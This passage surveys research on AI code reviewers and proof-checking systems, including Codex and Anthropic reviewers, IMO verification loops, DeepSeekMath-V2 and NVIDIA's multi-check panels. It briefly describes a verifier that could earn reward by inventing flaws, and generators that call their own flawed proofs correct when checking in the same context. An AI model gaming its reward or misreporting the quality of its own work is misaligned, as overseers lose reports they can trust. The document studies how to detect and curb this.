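### Known bugs in code by people and by Codex

Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall on bugs that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. They varied how much the newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could reason. It found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

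Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the reasoning budget shrank. Both results could arise because a model tends to miss the kinds of errors it makes. But Codex's remaining bugs may also be harder for any reviewer to find, for example because Codex had already removed the obvious ones. Testing a reviewer from another developer on the same bugs would help distinguish these explanations.

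Recall on all bugs is probably lower for both kinds of code, because the test includes only bugs that an earlier model had found, and so excludes any that both models miss.

### Anthropic's code reviewer

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer made up of several agents, which are copies of a model that work on separate parts of a task. Some look for bugs in parallel, and the system then checks the suspected bugs to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the agents examine each change in the context of the full codebase. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25.

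Before Anthropic adopted the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The number of findings depends on the size of the change:

| Lines changed | Pull requests with findings | Average findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 |

Small changes therefore have more than one finding per 100 lines, and large changes have fewer than 0.75. Large changes may contain fewer errors per line, or the reviewer may miss more of them.

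During the company's internal use, engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect (InfoQ, 2026). This probably underestimates the rate of false alarms, since an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. If engineers marked only one in 20 wrong findings, up to 20% of all findings could be wrong.

The reviewer can be useful. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they would not have noticed it. But neither company reports how its reviewer performs when it also sees the conversation that produced the code. The instructions can also differ. The review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* presents the code as a change "made by another engineer." This difference may not matter much, because Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had little effect on security ratings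 in a new context.

### A loop for checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are easier to evaluate than everyday code because experts can grade them against a common standard. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, has six problems worth seven points each, and full marks require a complete proof.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system in which one model writes, checks and revises its proofs:

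1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. This gives it more room to reason, since Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step.
3. It checks the solution under a new prompt, which contains only instructions, the problem and the solution. It must list the errors without correcting them, and separate critical errors from gaps in the justification.
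4. In an optional step, it reviews this list and removes any objections that are wrong.
5. It revises the solution using the list, then returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist.

One example the prompt gives of a critical error is inferring that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would mean that 2 > 3.

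Huang and Yang report that their system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of three models. For comparison, they cite an evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. In that evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked the best for people to grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also ran Huang and Yang's system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

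Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's accuracy. They had the impression that it rarely missed critical errors, and that a few more runs would probably catch any it did miss. It sometimes flagged steps that mathematicians would consider obvious.

### Training a model to check proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model specifically to check proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The model, which the researchers call a verifier, then learned to predict these scores. Its reward for each proof was

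1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

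The researchers also noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in a single pass, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They do not report how often this happened. The difference looks like an effect of checking in a separate context, but the verifier had also been trained to check proofs, so the new context may not be the main reason it did better.

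They then trained the generator to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. If the format is valid and any accurate self-assessment is also well justified, the rewards are:

| Proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
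| Fundamentally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A generator that fails to solve a problem therefore does better by admitting it. After this training, the model made 32 separate attempts at each of a list of candidate IMO problems. The proofs it scored highest were much better than average. The verifier graded this test, and the generator had learned to agree with the verifier, so human graders might have found a smaller difference. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to judge its work more accurately without a new session.

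For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used many separate checks as well. The trained generator wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked every proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that this process had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120.

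### New context or more computation

These systems can solve problems that the same models often fail to solve in one attempt. But they also use far more computation, better prompts and sometimes extra training. Isolating the effect of the separate context would require comparing each system with a version that runs the same loop but does the checks in the original conversation. Huang and Yang report no such comparison, and neither do Shao and colleagues in their main experiments.

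In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested an NVIDIA system on 30 problems worth a total of 210 points. Their results partly control for the amount of computation. With 128 attempts per problem from one version of their model, the top-ranked proofs scored 135 points, and doubling the number of attempts raised this only to 139. When the same version checked and revised its proofs over up to eight rounds, it scored 180.

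The revision rounds could produce up to 896 more proofs per problem, and the system also checked each proof more often, so the comparison is not equal. But if each doubling adds only about four points, extra attempts alone probably don't explain the whole gain. Revising proofs in response to critiques seems to help, though the experiment doesn't show whether the critiques had to come from a new context.

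An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *QED* that a model that wrote and checked a proof in one session tended to accept its own flawed arguments, a problem they call context contamination. Early versions of their system used separate calls to the same model, so the checker no longer saw the reasoning behind the proof, but it still often missed subtle flaws. They give no figures for either arrangement.

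Their later system checks proofs in a more structured way. It first compares what the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement. It also looks up every cited theorem, and checks individual steps only if the proof passes both tests. With GPT-5.5 writing and checking the proofs, the system accepted 17 of 214 proofs for research-level problems, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct.

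GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked these proofs, so checking in a separate context can evidently work well even with the same model. The improvement over the early versions may come from the more structured checks or from a stronger model. The sample is also small. If 16% of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of 17 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, even if the proofs were independent. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

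### How much repeated checks help

A single check can miss a flaw that the same model usually catches. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a flawed proof associated with Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics system (Feng, Trinh et al., *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). A checker based on GPT-5.4 rejected the proof in nine of ten runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of accepting the proof, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five checks in a row.

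Requiring a proof to pass many checks also means that more correct proofs are rejected. If a checker wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, the proof has a 77% chance of passing five independent checks, but only a 4% chance of passing 64.

Moshkov and colleagues measured this trade-off on 300 proofs, using three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, one with further training on worked examples, and one with further reinforcement learning on proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times, and a proof had to pass every check to be accepted. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs were correct.

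| Versions that check the proof | Checks | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Worked examples | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Worked examples and general release | 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning | 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The version trained on worked examples accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding eight checks by the reinforcement-learning version caught six of them, while adding eight by the general release caught only two, so the choice of additional checker mattered. The researchers did not test 16 checks by the worked-examples version, so it is unclear how many of the eight proofs it would have caught by itself.

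They used the two stricter versions together, even though this panel rejects many correct proofs. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a rejected proof can still be revised, or submitted if nothing better turns up.

Two wrong proofs passed all 24 checks. One had only a minor formal gap. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample shows its answer is wrong. Independent checks would be extremely unlikely to miss a flaw 24 times in a row unless each one was very likely to miss it, so more checks by the same models would probably not have helped.

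This test would count a proof as correct if the whole jury missed its errors. At the 2026 IMO, official human graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one above the threshold for a gold medal, but its own checkers and the jury had both estimated about 32. The difference came from two problems that the graders gave one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share. The requirement for unanimous approval was more reliable than these estimated scores. The system stopped searching on the four problems on which it got full marks, and kept looking for better proofs of the other two until time ran out.
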